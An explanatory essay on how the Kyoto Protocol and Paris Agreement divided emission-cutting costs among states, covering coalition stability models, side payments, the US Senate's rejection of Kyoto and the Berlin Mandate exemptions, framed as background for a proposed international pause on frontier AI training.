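# Uneven abatement costs in climate agreements and what they suggest about joining an AI pause

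## How Kyoto and Paris divided costs, and when a state gains by joining

Since 1992, governments have negotiated a series of treaties to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The two best known are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding ceilings for industrialised states, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every state chooses its own target. Cutting emissions cost some states far more than others, and that difference helped decide which of them joined, which left, and which obtained exemptions or payments. Several researchers have since proposed international limits on artificial intelligence, which raise the same question of which states will accept a limit that costs some more than others.

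The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI pause is an agreed halt or limit on training more capable ones, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a limit on training compute as the working example. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a system, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Finke points out that such a limit would not stop progress altogether, because better data and algorithms would still improve the systems below it.

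Pause cost here means what a state gives up, in income or in power, by accepting an AI pause. The counterpart in climate policy is abatement cost, which is what a state gives up to cut its emissions by a given amount. A coal-burning state that cuts its emissions has to close plants early and build others. A state that joined an AI pause would not have to replace anything, and most of its pause cost would be gains it never received. Its existing data centres would lose part of their value, but it would lose more in the income that untrained systems might have earned and the military or diplomatic weight they might have brought. A finance ministry can check an estimate of abatement cost against the price of a wind farm, but it has much less to check an estimate of pause cost against.

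### Who owed what under the treaties

The climate treaties begin with the framework convention, which governments concluded in New York in May 1992 and which took effect in March 1994. It commits the parties to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (United Nations, 1992). This means that all states share the duty to act, but not equally, and developed states should take the lead. According to the preamble, this is because developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per head in developing countries were still low and would have to grow with their economies.

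Negotiators applied the principle by sorting states into lists. Annex I of the convention contains the industrialised states and the former communist states of Europe, which undertook to limit their emissions with the aim of returning to 1990 levels. Annex II contains the richer members of that group, which also promised to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures that developing countries take. Under the convention, how far developing countries meet their own commitments depends on that money and on transfers of technology. Economists would call this a side payment, meaning money, quota or a concession on another issue that a state receives in return for joining. Parties also agreed to consider economies that depend on fossil fuel exports and would lose customers as other states cut emissions. UN texts use the term "response measures" for climate policies when discussing the harm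 they do to other economies.

The UN climate convention set no binding national ceilings on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set them for Annex I states but not for developing countries. In the United Nations text of the protocol, each state's ceiling for the five years from 2008 to 2012 is five times a set percentage of its emissions in a base year, 1990 for most. The ceilings apply to six gases together and were meant to bring these states' combined emissions at least 5 per cent below their 1990 level. UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period* lists the national figures.

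| Target for 2008–2012, against 1990 | States |
|---|---|
| −8% | The 15 EU members of 1997, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Monaco, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| −7% | United States (never ratified) |
| −6% | Canada (withdrew, with effect from December 2012), Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| −5% | Croatia |
| 0% | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| +1% | Norway |
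| +8% | Australia |
| +10% | Iceland |

The 15 EU members pooled their 8 per cent Kyoto reduction targets and redistributed them among themselves, so some had much harder national targets than others.

Two states with the same percentage in this table could face very different costs, depending on how fast their economies had grown since 1990 and what fuels they burned. A state whose heavy industry had collapsed after 1990 could meet a target of zero percent without effort and still have emission rights left over. These leftover rights are known as surplus allowances, and critics called them "hot air". They were worth money because Article 17 of the protocol allowed states with targets to trade emission rights, provided that trading supplemented cuts at home. States could also buy offset credits, which are rights to emit earned by paying for cuts in places without a cap, in practice through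 projects in developing countries.

The protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I states that accounted for at least 55 per cent of Annex I's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Large emitters with more than 45 per cent of those emissions could therefore block the treaty by staying out together. After the United States, the largest emitter in Annex I, decided not to ratify, Russia's share became decisive, and the protocol entered into force only in February 2005. A party could leave easily, since Article 27 let it withdraw on a year's notice after its first three years. The parties could change a state's target only with that state's written consent, and they could attach binding consequences to non-compliance only by amending the protocol.

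Under Kyoto, negotiators settled a state's share of the cost through a table of targets in an annex, whereas under Paris each government decides its own share. Article 4 of UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* obliges every party to prepare and communicate a "nationally determined contribution", or self-set target, and to submit a new one every five years. Each is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Parties must pursue domestic measures aimed at their targets, but the agreement does not make reaching the target a legal duty. It still gives developed and developing states different responsibilities, though in softer wording. Developed states "should" adopt absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing states to move towards such targets over time.

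A government that sets its own commitments can join at almost no cost, which raises doubt about how much its membership changes. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, raised this doubt early about the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, each signed by about 150 states. It asked whether so many signatures meant full cooperation or whether governments had only written down what they would have done anyway.

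### The joining condition

A state gains by joining a treaty if its gain from the cuts that its membership brings about, plus side payments and avoided penalties, exceeds its own cost:

b × K + s + p > c

K is the number of extra cuts that happen because the state is a member, b is what each cut is worth to the state, s is the side payment, p is the penalty it would suffer if it stayed out, and c is what membership costs it beyond what it would have spent anyway.

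In weighing whether to join, a state counts only the emissions cuts that depend on its own membership. It benefits from all other cuts whether or not it joins, because nobody can limit a more stable climate to the states that paid for it. Free riding means benefiting from other states' efforts without making any of one's own, and it can tempt even a state that gains a great deal from the treaty as a whole.

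In a simple example, three states, A, B and C, can each make one emissions cut. Every cut gives each of the three states a benefit of 4, and making one costs A 3, B 6 and C 9. States in a treaty make a cut whenever its total benefit to them exceeds its cost, while a state outside the treaty makes a cut only if its own benefit exceeds the cost.

| Situation | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
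| No treaty: only A cuts | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| A and B in a treaty, C outside: A and B cut | 5 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| All three in the treaty: all cut | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| What each would get by leaving the full treaty alone | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 |

Without a treaty only A cuts, because a cut is worth 4 to the state making it, which is more than A's cost of 3 but less than B's 6 or C's 9. If all three join, each cut is worth 12 to the group, which exceeds even C's cost, so all three cut and the total net gain doubles from 9 to 18. But C's net gain falls from 4 to 3, and C would get 8 by leaving if A and B carried on. B's cut would still benefit the pair, bringing them 8 at a cost of 6. C therefore needs a payment of at least 5 to stay.

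The last row of the table shows how much A and B can afford to pay C. If B left, C would stop cutting too, because its cut would cost 9 and bring A and C only 8 together. B would end with 4, compared with 6 inside the treaty. If A left, it would keep cutting because its own cut brings it more than it costs. B would also cut, for the joint benefit of B and C, but C would not, and A would end with 5 instead of 9. A can therefore give up 4 and B can give up 2 before either prefers to leave, which makes 6 in total, 1 more than the 5 C needs. If A pays C 3.5 and B pays C 1.5, the final payoffs are 5.5 for A, 4.5 for B and 8 for C, and with these side payments no state gains by leaving.

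They would not always be enough. If C's cost rises from 9 to 11, the full treaty is still worth having, since C's cut brings the group 12. But the three states' total payoff under the treaty is now 16, while their payoffs from leaving still add up to 17. No division of the 16 can give every state as much as it would get by leaving, so the treaty fails even though the three together would be better off with it. A treaty among states with unequal costs can hold only while the low-cost members gain enough to make up for what the high-cost members would gain by leaving.

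### Self-enforcing treaties among equal and unequal states

Economists split this test in two. An agreement is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). D'Aspremont and colleagues devised both conditions in 1983 for price cartels, which have a similar problem because a firm that stays outside gets the high price without restricting its own output. *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) uses a version with side payments, taken from earlier work by Eyckmans and Finus. It requires the members' total payoff to at least equal the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. In the example, the total is 18 and the sum is 5 + 4 + 8 = 17, so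 the agreement meets the condition.

States need such a test because no court can enforce a treaty against them the way it can enforce a contract against a firm. An injured state may go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot force the offending state to appear or to accept punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member stays because it benefits from staying.

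Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource. This conclusion, which has shaped the field since, holds both in a model where states choose once whether to sign and in one where they meet repeatedly and indefinitely.

In the simplest case, all states are identical. Each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2, so a state acting alone cuts one unit. A member of a treaty with k members counts the benefit to all k of them and so cuts k units. If it leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit, and each of the k − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less because it counts the benefit to one fewer state. Total cuts fall from k² to (k − 1)² + 1, so the state that leaves loses 2k − 2 in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in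 costs. The loss is at least as large as the saving only when k is 3 or less. This limit doesn't depend on how many states there are in the world or how large the benefits and costs are.

An FAO worked example illustrates this with ten states. Without a treaty, each earns 3,800. When three sign, each signatory earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. If a fourth state joined, its earnings would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. If all ten signed, each would earn 20,000, but any one of them could earn 32,600 by leaving while the other nine kept to the treaty. The stable treaty of three raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12 per cent of the possible gain, since full cooperation would yield 200,000.

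The stable treaty size of three depends on the particular curves in this model. In the other variants FAO lists, the stable treaty has anywhere from no members to all of them. Barrett's point about gains still holds when the curves change. The model allows a treaty with many members only where full cooperation would have improved little on what states do separately, so a large number of signatures is weak evidence that a treaty is strong.

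The parties to Kyoto were not identical, however, and differences between states change the result, mainly because they make side payments more useful. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that stable coalitions include only a fraction of the negotiating countries, but that members can use their own gains to pay others to join, in some schemes until every country cooperates. They added that this expansion requires some form of commitment. A state that pays others to join also has more to gain by leaving, since it could then enjoy the additional cuts for free, and it may leave unless something binds it.

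The most hopeful figures come from McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, who simulated 20 unequal states that could trade pollution permits. When the ratio of benefits to costs was one, stable coalitions closed 47 per cent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, against 5 per cent for equal states. Measured in payoffs, they closed 72 per cent of the gap, against 9 per cent for equal states. Trade explains much of the difference. A state that cannot cut pollution cheaply can buy permits from one that can, and both lose the gains from this trade if they leave. Colmer, in a working paper for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, also found that participation rises with inequality among states, provided the members share the surplus by a rule that starts from what each could get outside the agreement.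 Several older sharing rules did not produce this result.

The outlook is worse without transfers. In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) model states that differ in how much they gain from emitting and how much they suffer from pollution. Large coalitions can form without transfers in this model, but only by including states that gain much from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and these states hardly contribute. Pavlova and de Zeeuw conclude that, unless members can pay one another, a small treaty among countries that matter is better than a large one filled out with countries that contribute little.

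Diamantoudi and colleagues are even more sceptical. In their model, inequality alone does not enlarge a treaty. Transfers can draw in many states that suffer little from pollution, but a stable treaty still contains at most two of the states that suffer most, and emissions barely fall. Their results differ from Pavlova and de Zeeuw's partly because they assume that damage rises ever faster as pollution accumulates, whereas Pavlova and de Zeeuw assume that it rises at a constant rate. They probably differ from McGinty's because the states in their model vary in how much pollution hurts them, while permit trade produces gains when states vary in what it costs to cut emissions. Abatement costs varied widely among the Kyoto parties, so McGinty's result is more relevant to them, though it relies on simulated countries with known payoffs and on a payment scheme that no climate conference has adopted.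 Real governments dispute the size of their own costs and have good reason to exaggerate them when payments depend on them.

### Entry thresholds and penalties

A state's demands for joining also depend on what it expects to happen if it refuses. The calculation for C assumed that A and B would keep the agreement going without it. Some theorists assume instead that the whole agreement collapses when one member leaves, and Grabisch and colleagues attribute much of the difference between pessimistic and optimistic models to this assumption.

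A rule on entry into force can make a treaty collapse by law when one state refuses to join. Suppose the three-state treaty starts only if all three ratify. If C refuses, only A cuts, and C gets 4 instead of 8. Membership gives C 3, so the smallest payment it can accept drops from 5 to 1. A and B would also fall back, to 1 and 4, and would pay up to 8 and 2 to save the treaty, so the most that C can extract rises from 6 to 10. Kyoto's 55 per cent rule put Russia in a similar position after the American refusal. However, A and B could let the treaty lapse and sign another as a pair, which would earn them 7 together against 5 without any treaty. C may well expect them to do so, which would weaken its threat.

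Charging C 5 for staying out would give it the same incentive to join as paying it 5, and A and B would keep their money. Penalties can also save a treaty that payments alone cannot. In the variant where C's cut costs 11, a penalty of 1 on any state that leaves lowers the combined outside payoffs from 17 to 14, so the treaty's total of 16 is enough to give every state at least what it would get by leaving. Grabisch and colleagues found similarly in their own model that a cost of exit could enlarge the stable coalition.

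The best-known design of this type is the climate club that the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015. Members agree on a target carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to penalize staying outside the club, so it does not depend on how much carbon the goods contain. Nordhaus's modelling suggested that without penalties only coalitions with minimal cuts are stable, while fairly small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition with deep cuts.

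States might not carry out such penalties. A tariff hurts consumers in the country that imposes it, and once C has decided to stay out for good, punishing it brings A and B no extra emissions cuts. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepted that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett proposed breaking the problem up into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Neither Kyoto nor Paris contains a trade penalty against outsiders, so governments that wanted a reluctant state to join had to rely on exemptions, easier targets and payments.

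## The United States and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States, the largest emitter in Annex I, was the reluctant state that mattered most to Kyoto. Under its constitution, the president negotiates and signs treaties, but ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty even when all 100 vote. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference opened, the Senate told President Clinton what kind of climate treaty it would not accept. The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol.

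### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its main sponsors, Democrat Robert Byrd and Republican Chuck Hagel, passed 95 to 0. It was a "sense of the Senate" resolution and was not binding. The Senate advised against signing any climate agreement that would set new limits for Annex I states without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period", or that would cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States". An acceptable agreement had to avoid both. The Senate also asked that any agreement submitted to it come with an analysis of its costs and an explanation of the laws needed to carry it out.

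The first condition clashed with a promise the American government had already made. At Berlin in 1995, the parties to the climate convention agreed to negotiate limits for Annex I states and no new commitments for developing countries, since developed states were supposed to act first. Clinton's negotiators accepted this "Berlin Mandate" against the advice of several members of Congress. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), their own proposals in 1997 involved developing countries but did not require binding cuts from them.

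In the debate, transcribed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), senators gave several reasons for supporting the resolution. The most common was that energy-intensive firms would move to countries without limits. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six heavy industries, including steel, cement and chemicals. It concluded that limits on participating countries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to non-participating ones. In the joining condition, such a shift would raise c, the American cost, and reduce K, the extra cuts that American membership brought about, because a steel mill that moves to Mexico still emits.

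Many senators also doubted that a treaty without developing countries could work. Hagel expected China to become the largest emitter by 2015. Byrd expected China to burn 42 per cent of the world's coal that year, compared with 16 per cent for the United States.

Senators took their estimates of the cost to the American economy from consultants and unions. Hagel cited Charles River Associates, a modelling firm, for a loss of economic growth of 1 per cent a year, rising to 3 per cent, and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, for a loss of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Senators had no official estimate to compare with these because the administration had just abandoned its attempt to produce one. In March 1998, three months after Kyoto, Janet Yellen, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress that a full authoritative analysis was still not possible (Yellen 1998, *Testimony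 of Dr. Janet Yellen*).

Some senators spoke mainly for their own states. Mitch McConnell said 25,000 people in Kentucky had jobs that depended directly on coal, and Pat Roberts of Kansas warned farmers about limits on diesel and livestock. Each state has two senators regardless of population, so the senators of 17 states with a lot to lose can stop a treaty even if it would cost the country very little.

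### Signature and rejection

At Kyoto, the American delegation first held out for a target equal to its 1990 emissions. It accepted a 7 per cent cut after Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. The United States got most of what it wanted on how it could meet the target, including permit trading and offset credits. But developing countries accepted no binding targets, so it got almost nothing on the Senate's first condition.

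The White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) repeated Clinton's pledge not to submit the protocol to the Senate without "meaningful participation from key developing countries". This condition was looser than the Senate's, but he still could not meet it. His officials tried to interest China and other countries in voluntary targets that would rise or fall with economic output, but had no immediate success. In November 1998 President Menem of Argentina announced that his country would take on a voluntary target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. Argentina was too small an emitter to change many votes in the Senate, and Clinton left office in January 2001 without submitting the protocol.

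President George W. Bush announced in March 2001 that he opposed the protocol. Repeating the Senate's two conditions, he said that Kyoto exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He also cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective. That overstated the vote, which took place before the protocol existed. Some supporters of the resolution, such as Patty Murray of Washington, said in the debate that they wanted a climate treaty. But the protocol clearly failed the Senate's first condition, because it contained no scheduled commitments for developing countries.

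### The dispute over cost

It is harder to say whether Kyoto also failed the second condition, because two parts of the American government published very different cost estimates in 1998. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, gave a range of $13 billion to $397 billion in 2010, or 0.1 to 4.2 per cent of GDP, in its summary of *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity* (1998).

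The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, later compared the two at the request of Senators Ernest Hollings and John Kerry. Its *Climate Change* (2004) explains that the Energy Information Administration used two measures of loss. Loss of potential GDP is the output the economy can no longer produce, even at full employment, because energy is more expensive. Loss of actual GDP adds the costs of adjustment, such as temporary unemployment when energy prices rise. The Energy Information Administration modelled six cases, with American emissions in 2010 ranging from 24 per cent above the 1990 level to 7 per cent below it. Across these cases, potential GDP falls by 0.1 to 0.8 per cent and actual GDP by 1.0 to 4.2 per cent. The published range of 0.1 to 4.2 per cent combines the smallest loss of potential GDP with the largest loss of actual GDP.

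| Estimate for 2010 | Loss (billions of 1992 dollars) | Share of GDP | Price per metric ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council: widest trading, including Eastern Europe and key developing countries | 7 | 0.07% | $14 |
| Council: trading among Annex I and key developing countries | 12 | 0.11% | $23 |
| Council: trading among Annex I states only | 23–26 | 0.23–0.24% | $54–56 |
| Council: all cuts at home (auditors' calculation) | 54–60 | 0.54–0.55% | $192–200 |
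| Energy Information Administration: 7% below 1990, all cuts at home, potential GDP | 72 | 0.8% | $348 |
| Energy Information Administration: same case, actual GDP | 397 | 4.2% | $348 |

The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by $390 billion. Adjustment costs account for $325 billion of this. The Council left them out because it assumed that the economy would move smoothly to higher energy prices. Without them, and with all cuts made at home, the two estimates are fairly close, at $72 billion from the Energy Information Administration and $54 billion to $60 billion from the Council. Different growth assumptions explain part of the remaining gap. The agency expected the economy to grow by about 41 per cent between 1995 and 2010, while the Council expected about 37 per cent, and a larger economy must cut more emissions to reach the same target.

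Permit trading explains a much smaller part of the gap in dollars, but its proportional effect is about as large. Trade among Annex I states cuts the Council's figure by more than half, and including key developing countries lowers it to $7 billion to $12 billion, between a fifth and an eighth of what the same cuts would cost at home. Trading would also have reduced the adjustment costs, because it lowers the price of carbon. In the Energy Information Administration's mildest case, the United States buys a large part of its reductions abroad, the carbon price is $67 a ton instead of $348, and the loss of actual GDP is $96 billion. That is probably the agency's most relevant figure for the treaty governments signed, and it is still at least eight times the Council's $7 billion to $12 billion.

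Neither of the figures that politicians liked to quote was a good central estimate. The $397 billion case excluded emissions trading, which the protocol allowed, and gave no credit for forests or for cuts in gases other than carbon dioxide. It also assumed a three-year transition starting in 2005, and the Energy Information Administration acknowledged that a longer one could cost less. Much of the projected loss was temporary, falling from 4.2 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 0.8 per cent in 2020. Even in 2010 the economy would have been about 30 per cent larger than in 1996.

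The Council's estimate of $7 billion to $12 billion left out the unemployment that senators were most worried about. It also assumed that key developing countries would take part in trading, although they had refused targets at Kyoto. Limiting trading to Annex I states roughly doubled or tripled the estimated cost. The administration's evidence that Kyoto met the Senate's second condition therefore relied partly on the first condition being met.

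Both administrations quoted the end of the range that suited them. In July 2002 James Connaughton, who chaired Bush's Council on Environmental Quality, told a Senate committee that Kyoto would have cost "up to $400 billion" in 2010. The General Accounting Office traced this figure to the most expensive of the six cases. It sent a draft of its comparison to the White House, where Connaughton's council and the Council of Economic Advisers jointly called it incorrect, incomplete and lacking in rigour. The office rejected the criticism.

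A low national cost could still have meant heavy losses in some states. The Council expected petrol to cost 4 to 6 cents a gallon more and the average household to pay $70 to $110 more a year for energy. But the Energy Information Administration projected that coal consumption in 2010 would be 18 to 77 per cent lower than without the treaty, depending on the case. This mattered more to a senator from West Virginia or Kentucky than the effect on national GDP.

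Neither of these official studies put a figure on what the United States would gain from Kyoto. The White House analysis described the benefits as real and large in the long run but too uncertain to quantify. It cited the economist William Cline's estimate that a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations would cost the American economy about 1.1 per cent of GDP, or $89 billion a year. The protocol would have prevented only part of that damage, and most of the benefit would have come long after Americans began paying for it. The Council judged the treaty a reasonably priced insurance policy, but the Energy Information Administration's figures made the case weak for a government that counted only American benefits.

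### Why negotiators agreed to a treaty the Senate would reject

Political scientists often treat a treaty negotiation as a game on two levels, in which a government bargains abroad and then must win approval at home. A forward-looking government should agree only to terms it can ratify, and other governments should not waste concessions on terms it cannot. At Kyoto, the US government agreed to terms it could not ratify and other governments made concessions on them, despite the Senate's warning. To find out why, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate negotiations or followed them closely. They first asked an open question, then read out three explanations for comment.

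One explanation is that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. A hostile legislature can help a delegation in negotiations, because the delegation can refuse concessions by saying that the legislature would reject them. Byrd said in 2003 that he had wanted to strengthen the American negotiators. Some Europeans suspected such a tactic, while others overestimated the president's power over the Senate. One German recalled the general belief that Clinton could push the agreement through if he really wanted to. Other interviewees did not believe that experienced diplomats could have been so mistaken about a unanimous vote.

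The second explanation is that European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Only the Germans, whose delegation had been under strong pressure to bring home an ambitious result, gave this explanation notable support. Most interviewees rejected it, pointing out that the Europeans had made large concessions on emissions trading to keep the United States in, and that few people at Kyoto thought the treaty could survive without American participation.

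The third explanation received the most support and also the sharpest criticism. It holds that Clinton and Gore had already given up on Senate ratification and wanted a treaty that would make them look climate-friendly. Supporters cited Gore's intervention at Kyoto and the lack of any serious campaign to win over senators afterwards. Several other interviewees called the explanation cynical, saying that both men cared about the issue and that the administration kept looking for a version it could ratify until the talks in The Hague, near the end of Clinton's term. Hovi and colleagues also object that if Clinton had wanted to blame the Republicans for the treaty's failure, he would have done better to send it to the Senate and let them vote it down.

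The interviews took place about ten years after Kyoto, and some interviewees had their own work to defend, so the ranking of the explanations is only rough evidence about motives. Hovi and colleagues also interviewed nobody from developing countries, so they could not ask whether a better offer might have persuaded those governments to accept commitments. The accounts of Gore's visit are more useful because several people witnessed it. They suggest that the American delegation voluntarily gave up the easier target, which made ratification even harder.

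### The contrast with the Montreal Protocol

The United States had readily joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an earlier environmental treaty that set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Senate approved it in 1988 without a dissenting vote. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would be more than a hundred times the costs. The country would have gained from cutting its use of these chemicals even if no other country had done so. In the joining condition, b × K was so much larger than c that the United States needed neither a side payment nor a threat to join.

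Other states had less to gain, and the Montreal Protocol offered them both trade penalties for staying out and help with joining. Members banned trade in the restricted chemicals with non-members, and later trade in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and export markets, and a chemical firm could not escape the limits by moving there and selling back to members. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund, financed by developed countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs. China and India, which had stayed out, joined in the following two years.

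The Montreal Protocol addressed two of the problems that senators later raised about Kyoto, since it bound developing countries and its trade measures reduced the risk that industry would move abroad. Yet it gave developing countries a ten-year delay, which might not have passed the Byrd-Hagel test because, on a strict reading, their commitments did not fall "within the same compliance period" as those of developed states. Senators had accepted these unequal timetables in a treaty that was cheap and plainly worth having, which suggests that Kyoto's cost had much to do with their insistence on equal treatment. The comparison cannot prove this, because the two treaties differed in many other ways. For example, a few chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons and were developing substitutes, whereas a limit on carbon dioxide would affect almost every business and household.

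### Condition or pretext

The U.S. demand that developing countries accept commitments may have been a real condition that a better treaty could have met, or an excuse to refuse any treaty.

Byrd told the Senate that human activity was probably changing the climate and that governments should act immediately. He said developing countries would not need targets as strict as American ones. Their first commitments could be "relatively modest" and become stricter over time, depending on each country's level of development. After discussions with Byrd's staff, Kerry interpreted the resolution's phrase "the same compliance period" as allowing a poor country several extra years if it was making an honest effort. Max Baucus of Montana read the resolution the same way and suggested using emissions trading to bring developing countries in. He reported that Timothy Wirth, the State Department official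 in charge of climate policy, had called Byrd's text "largely on the button".

A complaint from Jon Kyl of Arizona also supports this reading. He voted for the resolution but thought it was too weak, because developing countries could satisfy it with very easy targets as long as they followed the same timetable. If Kyl was right, a Chinese promise just to slow the growth of emissions could have met the first condition. The demand also made economic sense, since a treaty that drove industry to countries without limits would have cost more and achieved less.

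There is evidence that some senators used the condition on developing countries as a pretext. Hagel, the other main sponsor, argued that scientists had not shown that there was a problem to solve. He also told Kerry that he opposed "any sort or form of emissions trading", although trading was the most obvious way to reduce the costs he complained about and to pay developing countries for taking part. Kyl presumed that many supporters of the resolution would not accept binding limits under any circumstances, and Kerry, who voted for it, said that some of its cosponsors wanted no treaty. The condition was useful to such senators because developing countries were almost certain to refuse it. Byrd himself noted that China had consistently rejected binding obligations. Even if China had accepted them, senators could still have voted no under the second condition, because the resolution did not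 define "serious harm".

Bush's actions in 2001 also suggest that the cost mattered more than the exemption. During his campaign he had opposed Kyoto but promised legislation to limit carbon dioxide from American sources. As president he dropped that promise too, although it had never depended on what China or India did. The American exits from the Paris Agreement suggest the same, because developing countries do set targets under that agreement, though a different president made those decisions much later.

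Both readings are true of some senators, but the unanimous vote doesn't show how many belonged to each group. Ratification depended more on those numbers than on anyone's sincerity. A treaty that bound China would have won over Byrd's group if its cost was tolerable, but 34 senators who objected to the cost or the science could still have stopped it. So commitments from developing countries were probably necessary for American ratification, but there is little reason to think they would have been enough.

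## Exemptions for developing countries and easier targets for some rich ones

Governments agreed to the exemption that American senators attacked in 1997 at the first conference of the parties to the climate convention (COP1), held in Berlin in April 1995. The parties have met almost every year since. When the latest conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, rich and poor states were still arguing about who owes what.

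### The Berlin Mandate

Delegates in Berlin concluded that the promises of 1992 were inadequate and opened talks on a protocol that would set numerical limits for Annex I states after 2000. Under the decision's key clause, the talks would "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I" (reprinted in Morrissey, 1996, *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress). Countries outside Annex I kept only the general duties they had accepted in 1992, such as reporting their emissions.

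The decision repeats the convention's arguments about past emissions and emissions per head. In the mid-1990s, annual carbon dioxide emissions per head were about 20 tonnes in the United States, less than 3 in China and less than 1 in India. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries also argued that they had less money to spend on cuts and that development and ending poverty came first.

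Gustave Speth, head of the UN Development Programme, presented this as a duty. The UNFCCC's *Draft report of the Conference of the Parties on its first session* (1995) records him saying that Annex I states had to "act first and to act most" because they had done most to use up the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. India's reasoning was more practical. *Despite Third World pressures, the Northern countries refused self-restraint*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, explained that rich states had to cut emissions first so that poor ones had room to emit more.

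Developing countries could also point out that rich countries had not yet kept their first promise. Most Annex I states were not on course to return their emissions to 1990 levels, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995), a record of the talks by independent observers. China and several oil exporters wanted those states to meet their existing commitments before anyone discussed new ones.

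Some governments wanted a less rigid division. Germany had circulated a paper proposing different commitments for different categories of developing countries. New Zealand wanted the highest-emitting developing countries to join developed ones in leading the reductions, and Australia opposed limiting action to one group of states. China replied that it could not accept new categories of countries, and the other developing countries also consistently rejected the German idea.

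India broke the deadlock by gathering 72 developing states, without the oil exporters, behind a draft that called for stronger commitments from Annex I countries alone. On the last night Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, shuttled between a room of developing countries and a room of rich ones until they agreed at six in the morning. The rich countries dropped their demand for commitments from developing countries, which in turn accepted a text that mentioned reduction objectives for Annex I countries but gave no figures.

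### A fixed list and changing economies

The Berlin decision depended on Annex I, a list of countries that governments had drawn up in 1992. A country not on the list could volunteer to take on the commitments of those that were, and the parties could amend the list only with the consent of the country concerned. Morrissey reports that by 1996 critics were complaining that there was no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. American negotiators were also saying that they would probably support medium- or long-term goals only if all countries took part.

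China emitted about 11 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990, about 14 per cent in 1997 and just under a third by the mid-2020s. India's share rose from less than 3 per cent in 1990 to between 3 and 4 per cent in 1997 and about 8 per cent by the mid-2020s. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, well before 2015, the date Hagel had given the Senate. The arguments made in Berlin have held up better for India than for China. Emissions per head in India are still about half the world average, while those in China have exceeded the European Union's for more than a decade.

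Several smaller states grew rich but stayed in the exempt group. South Korea joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, a year before Kyoto but had no target under the protocol. Singapore now has a higher income per head than most Annex I states. Qatar was already wealthy in 1992 and emits more carbon dioxide per head than any Annex I state. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also outside Annex I.

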